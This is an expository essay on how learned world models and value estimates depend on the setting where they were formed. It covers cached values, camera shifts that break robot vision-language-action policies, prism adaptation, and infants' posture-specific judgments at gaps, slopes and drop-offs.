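# How learned world models and values depend on the setting in which they were formed

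## What is learned and what it depends on

A world model is what a learner uses internally to predict what will happen next, especially as a result of its own actions. A value representation is whatever the learner has stored that ranks outcomes, states or actions as better or worse. People, other animals and artificial agents all acquire both through particular sensors and a particular body, in particular surroundings and among particular other agents, which together make up the learning setting. The target setting is where the learner later uses what it has learned, and it often differs from the learning setting. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers call the use of old learning in a new setting transfer, which may help, do nothing or do harm.

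Churchill (1932), the British politician, described a harmful case. On the night of 13 December 1931, he got out of a taxi near the middle of Fifth Avenue in New York and started to cross. He looked left, saw headlights some 200 yards away, judged that he had time, and walked in front of a car coming from his right at 30 to 35 miles an hour. He wrote that "habit played me a deadly trick". British traffic keeps to the left, so a pedestrian in the middle of a two-way British road has to watch for cars from the left, whereas in New York they come from the right.

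His eyes and legs worked normally, and he wanted to avoid being hit as much as he did in London. Only the rule that drivers followed was different. He had just spent most of an hour in a cab that followed the American rule, yet this did not change where he looked. This is limited evidence, since it is one man's account of a dark, wet night when he was in a hurry. But machine learning has a similar case that experimenters can repeat at will.

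Pong is an Atari video game of table tennis in which each player moves a paddle up and down. Programs learn to play it very well by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) identified a fault that nobody had noticed, which is that the trained agents had come to rely on the opponent's paddle. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a close guide to the ball's height. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The agents play worse in this version, although it is no harder for a person. The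 usual pictures of which parts of the screen matter to an agent had helped to hide the fault, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

Blüml and colleagues then compared agents with people on 15 Atari games, each in its original form and in one altered form, usually an easier one. The agents had trained for 200 million frames, and the people, who numbered about 130, had trained for 10 to 15 minutes. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 games and lower in two. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep-network agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15. The comparison has two limitations. The researchers picked these games partly because most agents did badly on the altered versions, and the people could keep learning during their 15 minutes with each new version, while the agents could not. The study shows that a high score can depend on a cue that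 a trivial change removes, but it does not measure how often that happens.

### The parts of an environment

Describing such failures requires saying which part of the setting changed. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the standard scheme. The state s is the true condition of everything that matters, including the robot's own joints. The learner rarely has access to the state. It gets observations that depend on the state, such as camera images or touch signals, and takes an action a. The dynamics are the rule by which the next state s′ follows from the present state and the action, written as a probability, P(s′|s,a), because outcomes are usually uncertain. A reward function r(s,a) assigns a number to each state or action. The survey counts other agents as part of the state, but they should be listed separately because they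 follow their own rules and, like the drivers of New York, can differ when nothing else does.

Each part can change while the others stay fixed. The examples below are game variants from Blüml and colleagues, except the one for rewards, which is imaginary.

| Part | What it is | A change to that part |
|---|---|---|
| States | The situations that can arise | Ms. Pac-Man runs through a maze with a new layout |
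| Observations | What the sensors deliver about the state | Objects on the screen take on new colours |
| Actions | What the learner can do | A fighter jet can fire only at obstacles it has no way round |
| Dynamics | How the next state follows from state and action | Drifting blocks of ice stand still |
| Rewards | The number that each state or action earns | A fruit worth 100 points is now worth 10 |
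| Other agents | Whoever else acts, and by what rule | The Pong opponent stops moving as the ball comes back |

Real changes usually involve more than one difference at once. In the altered version of Bank Heist, police cars chase the player all the time and each robbery pays more. People's scores dipped slightly in this version, but we cannot tell from them how much each change contributed.

From the learner's side, moreover, other agents vanish into the dynamics. Suppose another agent takes action b with probability π(b|s). The learner then experiences

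P(s′|s,a) = Σ π(b|s) T(s′|s,a,b), summed over b,

where T is the physical rule for what happens when the two act together. A different rule of the road changes π and therefore changes P, with T exactly as before. A learner that has stored only P has no means of telling new drivers from new physics. It gets harder still when the others are learning too. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, point out that learning partners change with experience, and potentially in response to the learner itself, so the target setting keeps moving while the learner is in it.

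The learner has a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Because the state is hidden, "situation" here means the history of observations and actions, or some summary of it. A learner can get a policy by copying demonstrations, without explicit predictions or values, or derive one from a world model and a value representation.

The reward function is part of the task and scores the present moment, while the value representation is part of the learner and estimates how well things will go from here on. That estimate can be wrong even when the reward function is perfectly clear. Meinert and colleagues also treat predicting consequences and comparing them as separate abilities, because either can fail without the other and each needs its own evidence. In the Fifth Avenue case, for example, the prediction failed but the valuation was fine.

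### Cached values and values computed from a model

One equation ties these pieces together:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), summed over s′.

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s. It equals the immediate reward plus the average value V(s′) of the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities and multiplied by the discount factor γ. This factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. V(s′) is the value of the best action available in s′, so the same equation applies at every later step of the task.

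Take a robot at a fork. Going left reaches a prize of 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise earns nothing; going right earns a sure 6. Let the moves themselves carry no reward and let γ be 1. Then

Q(left) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Q(right) = 1 × 6 = 6

The robot stores a value of 9 for going left and 6 for the certain alternative, so it goes left. A stored estimate that the learner uses without working out the consequences again is called a cached value. Suppose an actuator (one of the motors that move the robot) wears, and going left now reaches the prize only half the time. The true value of left drops to 0.5 × 10 = 5, but the stored value is still 9, so the robot keeps going left and loses one point per trip on average. Milder wear would not have made its choice worse. Left is the better action as long as it succeeds more than 60% of the time, so the robot can choose correctly even when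 its cached value of 9 is quite wrong.

A learner that stores the prize and the probability separately can measure the probability again, find that it is 0.5, multiply it by the prize, and switch to the right. A learner that stores only the product, 9, can't recover the two factors, because a certain prize of 9 and a 50% chance of 18 both give 9.

The robot can eventually correct a cached value. After each trip, a common learning rule moves the stored value a fixed fraction of the way towards the result. With a fraction of one tenth, the stored value of left falls from 9 towards 5 and, on average, drops below 6 on the 14th trip. The number of trips depends heavily on luck, since four misses in a row would be enough to take the value from 9 to about 5.9.

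A model also does not guarantee that a learner adapts quickly. Suppose the model-based learner estimates its probability of success as the average over all its trips, and has succeeded on 900 of 1,000. It then needs more than 3,000 trips at the new rate before its estimate falls below 0.6. The cached learner would have switched long before that. Keeping rewards and dynamics separate helps only if the learner also re-estimates the dynamics, which requires discarding old data at the right time.

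The main benefit of the split is that the two halves can come from different sources. The robot may discover the slipping actuator while doing some other job, with no prize available, and can then update all the values that depend on the actuator together. Or someone may tell it that the prize has shrunk from 10 to 5. If the actuator is still sound, the robot calculates 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and goes right without a trip to check, whereas a robot with only the cached 9 has to collect the smaller prize several times to correct that value. Meinert and colleagues list this kind of learning, in which an agent gathers knowledge before any reward makes it useful, among the ten properties they want in a long-lived agent.

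However, computing values from a model is slow when a task is long and branches many times, and any error in the model affects every value the learner computes from it. When the setting doesn't change, caching is usually the sensible choice because the learner can reuse stored values instead of working them out again.

### Early work on transfer, maps and senses

In an experiment on transfer published in 1901, the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres, and told them the true area after each guess. They then tested the same people on other shapes. With one exception, each person had improved more on shapes similar to the training rectangles than on dissimilar ones. The skill could be even narrower. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres on areas of 41 and half as much on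 areas of 42, though with only ten judgments of each, chance could explain a single difference like this.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task probably carries over to another only where the two share "identical elements". For instance, someone might judge a triangle's size by thinking of a rectangle of known size, or correct in both tasks for a habit of guessing too low. The theory is hard to test, because one often learns which elements were identical only by seeing what transferred. Still, it fits the example of the robot at the fork, where the old and new settings share the prize of 10 but not the 0.9, and the cached 9 combines the two.

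Accounts of world models usually start with Edward Tolman, an American psychologist who studied rats in mazes. His 1948 article on cognitive maps contrasted two views of the rat's brain. In the first, the brain works like a telephone switchboard that connects each incoming stimulus to a response, which would now be called a policy without a world model. In the second, it works like a control room that turns stimuli into a tentative map of routes and surroundings, now called a world model, and bases the response on that map.

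How literally Tolman meant his cognitive maps is disputed. Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that the maps were metaphors for causal relationships, that Tolman never left behaviourism, and that the literal reading of them as map-like representations inside the animal took hold only in the 1970s. Tolman hardly mentioned the maps again in the remaining twelve years of his career, which counts in favour of Delmore's view.

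The evidence for cognitive maps is also less settled than its fame suggests. In the best-known experiment, the "sunburst" maze of 1946, rats learned a roundabout path to food. When they found it blocked, they had to choose among many paths fanning out in all directions, and a good number took one that pointed towards the food. According to *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, textbooks leave out the follow-up studies, whose results are complicated, and by 1996 some researchers wanted to drop the idea that mammals form such maps. The distinction between a fixed response and a prediction that an animal can use in a new way does not depend on whether rats form cognitive maps.

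In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1934) held that each animal lives in its own environment, or *Umwelt*, which consists of everything it perceives and everything it brings about. This environment is only part of the surroundings that a human observer sees. His example was the tick, which has no eyes and finds its mammal hosts by the smell of butyric acid from their skin. Any learner's world model is likewise limited to what its sensors register, directly or through some trace.

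But the tick's dependence on butyric acid is not learned. A tick that dropped onto a rag soaked in the acid would be making a mistake similar to the one on Fifth Avenue, relying on a cue that used to be reliable in a setting where it no longer is. However, natural selection fixed the tick's response over many generations, and experience with rags need not change it. A pedestrian who grew up in New York would have looked the other way, and one who moves there can learn to. One test of whether a dependence is learned is to raise or train the same kind of individual in a different setting and see whether the dependence changes. For an artificial agent, the corresponding distinction is between what its designers built in, such as the position of a camera, and what it learned in training. The distinction is not always sharp, since what an animal inherits also affects what it learns easily, and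 one failure can have both kinds of cause.

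## When the sensors change

Designers choose where a robot's camera goes, but what the robot learns through the camera then depends on that choice. Suppose an arm has to reach for a cup. The picture gives the cup's position relative to the lens, whereas the motors need its position relative to the robot's base. If p_c is the position in the camera's coordinates and p_b the position in the base's coordinates, then

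p_b = R p_c + t,

where R is a rotation (which way the camera faces relative to the base) and t is a displacement (how far from the base it sits).

Most robot policies never receive R or t. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the camera stays put during training, R and t are constants, and the network learns to map pictures directly to movements with those constants mixed into its weights. No separate part of the network holds R, so nobody can swap in a new one. Similarly, the robot at the fork could not recover a prize and a probability from the single number 9.

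The size of the resulting error is easy to work out. Put the cup 50 cm in front of the base and swing the camera 15° around the base. The new picture is the one the old camera would have taken if the cup had swung 15° the other way. A policy that still applies the old R and t therefore reaches for a point that is also 50 cm from the base, but 15° to one side of the cup. The gap between the two points is

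2 × 50 × sin(7.5°) ≈ 13 cm,

which is wider than most cups. It grows in proportion to distance, so at one metre it would be 26 cm.

This assumes that the arm picks a target once and then reaches for it without looking again. A policy that repeatedly compared the gripper with the cup in the same picture and moved to close the gap would head 15° off course at every small step but still reach the cup. Its path would be only about 4% longer than a straight line, since 1/cos 15° ≈ 1.04. The harm done by moving the camera therefore depends on how well the policy uses feedback.

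### Prisms and restored sight

Prism goggles do something similar to people by shifting their whole view sideways. Senna, Piller and colleagues (2022), in *Recalibrating vision-for-action requires years after sight restoration from congenital cataracts*, used prisms that shifted the view by 11.31°, or 10 cm for a target 50 cm away. Participants first pointed at targets through plain goggles. They then pointed through the prisms and saw only the tip of their finger at the end of each movement. A cover hid the rest of the arm so they couldn't steer the hand onto the target as it moved. Finally, they pointed through plain goggles again without seeing their finger.

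People with normal sight at first miss in the direction of the shift, and correct most of the error within a few attempts. The curve error = a·x^b, fitted to successive attempts x by 20 sighted young people, had b = −0.49, which puts the error at the tenth attempt at about a third of the error at the first. When the prisms came off, the same people missed by about 4.5° in the opposite direction.

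The opposite error is the best evidence that the mapping from sight to movement had changed, because someone who had only decided to aim to the left could have stopped when the goggles came off. The change can also persist through another task. In *Prism adaptation does not alter configural processing of faces*, people who had worn left-shifting prisms then pointed 4.9° to the right, and were still off by 3.6° after a task with pictures of faces. It is less clear exactly what changes. *On the Mechanics of Immediate Corrections and Aftereffects in Prism Adaptation* lists the felt positions of the arm, the head and the eyes as possible contributors, and a correction to any of them can let a person point accurately.

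Senna and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether this ability depends on seeing early in life. They tested 20 Ethiopian children and adolescents who were born with dense cataracts and had surgery 5 to 19 years later. Before the prisms went on, they pointed as accurately on average as the sighted group, though with much more scatter. With the prisms on, they barely adapted. Their b was −0.09, which leaves about four fifths of the initial error at the tenth attempt, and their aftereffect was only about 2°. Sighted people whose vision the researchers had blurred to match had a b of −0.27, so poor eyesight explains only part of the difference.

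The cataract-treated group improved with time and matched the controls with blurred vision about two years after surgery, though this figure is rough because individuals varied a lot. These young people had a usable mapping from sight to movement well before they could revise it quickly, so a person can have the mapping without being able to update it quickly.

Going from touch to sight is a bigger change than looking through a prism, which only shifts the image, because the same shape is now encoded differently. In 1688 William Molyneux asked the philosopher John Locke whether someone born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would recognise them by sight on first seeing them. Held, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2011), in *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt*, tested five patients aged 8 to 17 within 48 hours of surgery on the first eye. Each patient felt or saw a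 shape, then had to pick it out from a pair. They got 98% right when they felt both the sample and the pair, and 92% when they saw both. When they felt the sample and saw the pair, they got 58%, where chance was 50%.

The researchers could test three of the five again, after five days, a week and about 20 weeks, with new shapes and no training in between. All three had improved, reaching about 80% correct according to Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See*. The link between touch and sight was evidently not usable at first, but it developed quickly through ordinary experience.

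This may not answer Molyneux's question. *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* describes Schwenkler's objection that the patients might have matched one seen shape with another by simple features such as the number of lines. In that case they may not yet have seen three-dimensional shapes at all, and would have had no seen shape to connect with the one they had felt. Held and colleagues thought a similar explanation for the improvement unlikely, since other work suggests that learning to parse a visual scene takes months. With five patients, the study can't settle this. Either way, knowing a shape by touch did not let them recognise it by sight on the first day.

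### Moved cameras

The robot policies in most of the recent camera tests are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Developers usually begin with a network trained on images and text from the web, and then train it on demonstrations by robots. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took ten such models and variants that did well on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and altered one thing at a time:

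- the position, distance or tilt of the outside camera
- the joint angles at which the arm starts
- the wording of the instruction
- the lighting
- the textures of the table and background
- the noise in the image, such as blur
- the layout, by adding objects or shifting the target.

The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Original | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
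|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, outside camera only | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four task suites | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 83.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
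| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 39.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |

Averaged over the ten rows, success falls from about 91% to 28% when the camera moves and to 31% when the arm starts in a different pose. No other change lowers average success nearly as much. π0's success drops to 15.8% when the camera moves and 6.6% when the arm's starting pose changes.

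Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest were fairly large. The outside camera could end up at twice its old distance, or anywhere from 15° to 75° around the scene. A person steering the arm by video would probably also need a moment to adjust.

When the outside camera is moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 59.7% of attempts with a second camera on the wrist, and only 16.8% without it. A wrist camera travels with the gripper, so its view of the gripper stays the same wherever the arm goes. But that experiment left the wrist camera's mounting unchanged. In *AnyCamVLA*, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested moving each camera. On the longest LIBERO tasks, the success rate of π0.5, the successor to π0, averaged 49.0% when they moved the outside camera and 28.6% when they moved the wrist camera. They also observed that a 3 cm shift at the wrist can halve the success rate. A wrist camera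 thus makes a policy less sensitive to changes in the other camera, but the policy then relies heavily on how the wrist camera is mounted.

Li, Jiang and colleagues tested smaller changes. In simulation, a π0 policy trained from a single viewpoint succeeded 65.3% of the time from that viewpoint, but only 6.3% after they rotated the camera 15° around the robot's base. On a real arm, with policies trained from five viewpoints, π0's success rate fell from 63.3% to 53.3%, 39.3% and 16.0% as they moved the camera by 5°, 10° and 15°. At those angles, the mapping learned in training would misplace an object 50 cm from the base by 4.4, 8.7 and 13.1 cm. We would expect a steady decline if the policy were still using that mapping, though we can't tell from success rates alone where the arm went wrong. GR00T N1.7, a newer model, did no better at 15°, succeeding 14.7% of the time.

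### Absolute positions and distances

A learner can also depend on the numbers its designers use to describe a place. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, studied this with an agent that turns and steps through rooms on a grid. They trained two kinds of world model, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, in one room, froze them, and measured how well each predicted the result of a single action elsewhere. Some models received the agent's coordinates and direction, some received its direction and its distances to the nearest obstacles, and some received all of these.

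The cleanest test moved the whole room, obstacles included, by 26 or 39 squares without changing any of the rules. Suppose the training room covers x from 0 to 12. A step forward from x = 5 leads to x = 6, and after the move the same step leads from x = 31 to x = 32. The rule "add one" covers both steps, but the network was trained only on numbers between 0 and 12, where many other formulas work equally well, and nothing in training favours the formula that also works at 31. The models with coordinates made larger errors after the move, while the models with distances were much more stable.

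The distance-based models were almost guaranteed to be stable, because distances don't change when everything moves together, so the network gets the same inputs as in training. Mesbah and Wu call this coding an optimistic reference. The models that received both coordinates and distances are more informative. The distances contained all the information they needed and were unaffected by the move, yet their errors still grew, to a level between those of the other two groups. Training in one room did not penalize them for relying on the coordinates.

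Leaving out absolute position also has a drawback. An agent that senses only distances can't use its current readings to distinguish two identical rooms, so it could not learn that only one of them contains a prize. Because places differ in value even though the rules of movement are the same everywhere, a coding that helps a world model transfer can remove information that the value representation needs.

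The study tests only two fairly old methods in a toy world, and it measures prediction errors rather than success at a task. Still, it shows that having a world model doesn't by itself protect a learner from a change of coordinates.

### Repairing the mapping

Fei and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that the models in the LIBERO-Plus table understand nothing and merely replay movements. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, the models tended to go for the original object anyway, and success dropped nearly to zero. Distracting objects did little harm to several models, but moving the target did a lot, as if they had learned a location more than an object.

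The camera failures themselves are weaker support than they look. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, divide a model into a part that turns the image into a spatial description and a part that turns the description into movements. They froze all of π0.5 and added two lists of 2,048 numbers each, which rescale and shift the features of the image:

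F′ = (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β.

Here F stands for the features, γ and β are the two lists, and ⊙ means that each feature gets its own multiplier. Setting these 4,096 numbers with one demonstration per task raised the success rate at new viewpoints from 48.5% to 87.1%. A larger repair inside the image-processing part, with 4.7 million adjustable numbers, reached 90.8%, and a conventional update of the whole model, with 467 million, reached 90.3%. If the problem had been in the part that produces movements, changing only the image features probably would not have worked so well.

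Heo and colleagues make the same case without collecting new demonstrations. About 30 times a second, their system redraws the incoming image as the training camera would have seen it and passes it to the unchanged policy. In the goggles experiment, this would be like cancelling the prism's effect so that no adaptation is needed. Across three sizes of camera shift, π0.5's success rate rose from 69.9% to 94.5%, and for the largest shifts it rose from 45.0% to 92.5%. The policy still had the skill and could use it once the images looked familiar.

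However, these repairs would help a robot that had memorised one movement for each scene just as much, because with its old view restored it could replay the old movement successfully. The repairs show that the camera fault lies in the spatial description, but they don't address the evidence about ignored instructions and displaced targets. Not all failures involve a camera, either. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained π0.5 to rotate a carrot and to push back a banana, and it could not then rotate the banana. It is too strong to say that a model "understands nothing" if it recovers after a change to 4,096 numbers, though the skill it recovers may be quite narrow.

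The remedies differ mainly in what they require. The redrawing method requires the positions of both the old and the new camera, which is reasonable for a fixed installation but not for a camera that someone has just knocked. Li, Jiang and colleagues avoid this by having the network predict each movement in the camera's coordinates and separately estimate R from the picture. A fixed formula then combines the two. This addresses the buried constant most directly, but on the real arm it raised π0's success rate at 15° only from 16.0% to 29.3%, which suggests that R is hard to estimate from one ordinary image.

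Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, rendered each moment of a simulated task from two cameras, trained the policy to take the same action for both, and penalized it when its two predictions differed. They blacked out the wrist camera throughout so that the policy couldn't rely on a view that never moved. On the camera part of LIBERO-Plus, a policy trained from a fixed camera scored 16.8%. Training on the paired pictures without the penalty raised this to 79.8%, and adding the penalty raised it to 87.2%. Applying the penalty to pictures of different moments instead lowered the score to 25.8%, so the policy gains from learning which pictures show the same situation, and not from smoother predictions in general.

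Most of the improvement came from seeing more viewpoints, and the training cameras were drawn from the same families of positions as the test cameras. On a real robot arm, with a camera placement absent from training, the method raised the success rate from 53.3% to 74.4%, but the test covered only three tasks, with ten attempts per task at each placement.

Fei and colleagues likewise trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% under changed starting poses. A new starting pose leaves the outside camera in place but puts the arm in an unfamiliar position, from which the policy needs movements that its demonstrations may never have included.

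## When the body or the actuators change

The policies that failed from a new starting pose in LIBERO-Plus still had the same arm. If the arm gets longer or one of its motors weakens, the same command moves it to a different place. The dynamics P(s′|s,a) then change even though the room and the objects in it stay the same. Human infants go through several such changes in their first year and a half. As well as growing, they learn to sit, crawl and walk, and they lose balance differently in each posture.

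### Infants at the edge of a gap

In *Specificity of Learning* (2000), the psychologist Karen Adolph tested whether infants who can judge a gap in one posture can also judge it in another. The 19 infants were nine months old and averaged 104 days of sitting experience but only 45 of crawling. She tested them at the edge of a platform with a 76 cm drop. When they sat, they had to lean out to reach a toy that an assistant held on a stick up to 90 cm away. When they crawled, the toy lay on a second platform, which the assistant could slide up to 90 cm away. Parents on the far side coaxed the infants to get the toy, and an experimenter caught those who fell.

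A gap that is easy for one infant can be impossible for another, so Adolph measured each infant's limit in each posture. She widened the gap by 6 cm after a success and narrowed it by 4 cm after repeated failure, until she found the widest gap the infant managed at least two times out of three. This limit averaged 26.6 cm for sitting and 10.1 cm for crawling. Gaps wider than an infant's limit counted as risky, and at 12 cm past the limit the probability of falling was above 90% in both postures.

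The infants fell on 19% of risky trials when sitting and 61% when crawling. Six tried every gap when crawling, including the 90 cm gap, although they judged gaps accurately when sitting. In both postures, the other 13 became more cautious as the gap widened, but when crawling they still tried many gaps they had no chance of crossing.

Infants usually tried again after a fall. When one fell on the first attempt at a gap, the experimenter presented the same gap again, and infants attempted it on 88% of these repeats. Most fussed a little when they fell, so the fall was probably unpleasant. But an adult caught them every time, so we can't tell what they would have learned from a hard landing.

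Every infant responded differently to the same gap width when sitting and when crawling, so a single cutoff for both postures can't explain the results. An infant who refused every gap over 30 cm, for example, would have looked sensible when sitting and reckless when crawling, because the crawling limit is lower. The 13 more cautious infants avoided gaps of 14 to 32 cm more often when crawling than when sitting, so they had some sense that they were less stable on their hands and knees, but they didn't allow enough for it. Adolph also repeated the experiment with 17 new infants and a platform that moved in both conditions, in case the distant platform had warned the sitting infants in the first version. The results were the same, and eight infants fell into the 90 cm gap when crawling but not when sitting.

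Adolph explains this with her sway model. A body holding itself up always sways a little, and it stays up as long as it doesn't sway further than its muscles can pull it back. Leaning over a gap leaves less room to sway. The body pivots around the hips in sitting, the wrists in crawling and the ankles in walking. Different muscles correct the sway in each posture, and the ground looks different from each. An infant therefore has to learn how to find its limit separately in each posture, and can do so through ordinary practice on a flat floor.

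The infants saw the same drop in both conditions, within one session, and acted differently. A fear of heights alone would not explain this. In the terms used earlier, such a fear could be a cached value attached to the sight of a drop, and this value would be low in any posture. The infants' choices must also have depended on what they expected their bodies to do.

The gap experiments can't separate the effect of practice from that of posture, because all the infants had practised sitting for longer than crawling, and sitting may simply be an easier posture from which to judge a gap. Adolph's earlier study of slopes helps because crawling was the practised posture. She followed infants from their first weeks of crawling until they had been walking for some time. At first they plunged headfirst down slopes that were far too steep, but after weeks of crawling they slid down these slopes or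 stayed at the top. When they began to walk, they tried to walk down the same slopes. Even on consecutive trials at one risky slope, they would avoid it when crawling but fall when walking. They improved again over weeks of walking, but no faster than they had when learning to crawl.

The slope study also shows that learning was flexible within a posture. The infants' bodies and skills changed every week, so a slope that was safe one week could be risky the next, yet their judgments kept improving. A rule such as "avoid anything over 20°" would soon have become inaccurate. The infants did not need practice on slopes, since a control group with equal time crawling and walking, but without the repeated tests, did about as well.

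Researchers disagree about how much fear contributes to infants' avoidance of drops. *Fear of Heights in Infants?* argues that researchers have confused avoidance with fear, and that infants refuse a drop because they perceive that they can't get down it. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* treats wariness of heights as a real emotional change that follows experience of moving around. One experiment supports this second view particularly well because it assigned infants to groups at random. Infants who couldn't yet crawl but drove a small powered vehicle became warier of heights than those who didn't drive one. Driving teaches infants nothing about balancing on their hands and knees, so the change must have been more general than learning the limits of a particular posture. An infant could develop this general wariness and still misjudge what its own body can do.

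### Whether crawling protects new walkers

The dispute is sharpest over infants who have just learned to walk. In *Cliff or Step?*, Kretch and Adolph (2012) tested 12-month-olds at a real drop-off of adjustable height. The 16 experienced crawlers refused to crawl over risky drops, while the 17 new walkers repeatedly stepped over the edge. The highest drop was 90 cm, taller than the infants. *Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016) reports that the walkers stepped off it on 50% of trials.

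Witherington and colleagues (2005) had found the opposite when they too compared 12-month-old crawlers with new walkers. They used a visual cliff, a table on which a sheet of safety glass covers an apparent drop. Kretch and Adolph report that 65% of the crawlers and 90% of the new walkers avoided the deep side. If walkers had to start again from nothing, they should have avoided it less often than the crawlers.

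Burnay, Cordovil and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Specific Locomotor Experiences on Infants' Avoidance Behaviour*, built a platform 75 cm high with a real drop at one end and a tub of water, level with the platform, at the other. They tested 102 infants, 58 crawlers and 44 walkers, once at each end. Each infant wore a harness on a slack rope that stopped any fall after 5 cm. At the drop, 31% of the crawlers and 36% of the walkers fell, which is not a significant difference. At the water, 28% of the crawlers and 34% of the walkers fell.

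The walkers' history matters more for this dispute. Those who fell from the real cliff and those who didn't had both been walking for 1.86 months on average, but those with more crawling experience before they walked were more likely to avoid falling. Burnay and colleagues conclude that new walkers already know what to look for at a drop-off and only have to recalibrate that knowledge to walking, which takes less time after a lot of crawling.

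The evidence for this effect of crawling is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The best statistical model for the real cliff used both age and crawling experience. At a given age, each extra month of crawling multiplied the odds of not falling by 1.46, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 2.42, so the data are compatible with no effect. On the water cliff, crawling experience was not a significant predictor. Total time since the infant first moved around independently was, but it includes time spent walking and rises with age. The measures of experience also rely on dates that mothers worked out from baby books, photographs and videos.

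Following the same infants over time avoids some of these problems. In a later experiment with this apparatus, 25 infants faced both cliffs as experienced crawlers, then after about three weeks of walking, and again after nearly five months. They avoided falling as crawlers, and their behaviour didn't change significantly when they became walkers. This is the most direct evidence against Adolph's account, because the infants were their own controls and were real beginners at walking in the second test. Still, a moderate setback could easily go undetected with only 25 infants, and they had already been tested on the apparatus as crawlers.

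The main experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Witherington and colleagues | Kretch and Adolph | Burnay and colleagues, 102 infants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Glass over the drop | An adult walks alongside and catches | A harness stops the fall |
| Trials | One | Many, at changing heights | One at each cliff |
| Groups | Crawlers and new walkers of the same age | Crawlers and new walkers of the same age | Crawlers and walkers of varied age and experience |
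| Result | New walkers avoided the drop more often | New walkers stepped over the edge, crawlers refused | Both groups fell about equally often |

The glass may help explain why the walkers did better, because it looks dangerous but feels solid. Burnay and colleagues note that Witherington's team counted an infant as crossing only when all four limbs were on the deep side. An infant who leaned out too far and then pulled back counted as avoiding the drop, although it would have fallen from a real cliff. This scoring makes both crawlers and walkers look more careful than they are, so it doesn't by itself explain the difference between them. It may matter more that crawlers reach the glass with their hands and can feel that it will hold them.

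The studies also differed in how much adults encouraged the infants. At the slopes and gaps, adults cheered, offered toys and food, and kept trials to 30 to 45 seconds, whereas trials on the visual cliff were long and quiet. *Locomotor Experience and Use of Social Information Are Posture Specific* (Adolph, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues, 2008) tested whether the cheering made new walkers reckless. Mothers encouraged 26 crawlers and 25 new walkers, all 12 months old, to descend an adjustable slope on some trials and discouraged them on others. The walkers went over the edge of a 50° slope on 75% of trials when encouraged and on more than half when discouraged. Karasik and colleagues then repeated the test with real drop-offs, where new walkers also fell while their mothers were telling them to stop. So encouragement has some effect, but it can't explain the whole conflict.

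Age might explain more of the difference. The walkers in Burnay's larger study were almost 15 months old on average, compared with 12 months for the beginners tested on slopes and drop-offs, and age was among the best predictors of who fell. But age doesn't explain the 90% on the visual cliff, since those walkers were also 12 months old.

Burnay's infants also had up to two and a half minutes at the edge, which gave them time to change posture. None of the eight walkers who lay on their bellies to explore the real cliff fell. At the water, 21 of the walkers who avoided falling sat down at some point, and none of those who fell did. A walker who sits or lies down can use what it learned as a sitter or crawler without transferring any of it to walking. Burnay and colleagues point out that the infants may have sat down because they had already noticed the danger. New walkers on Adolph's slopes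 could change posture too, but some who arrived on hands and knees stood up and fell.

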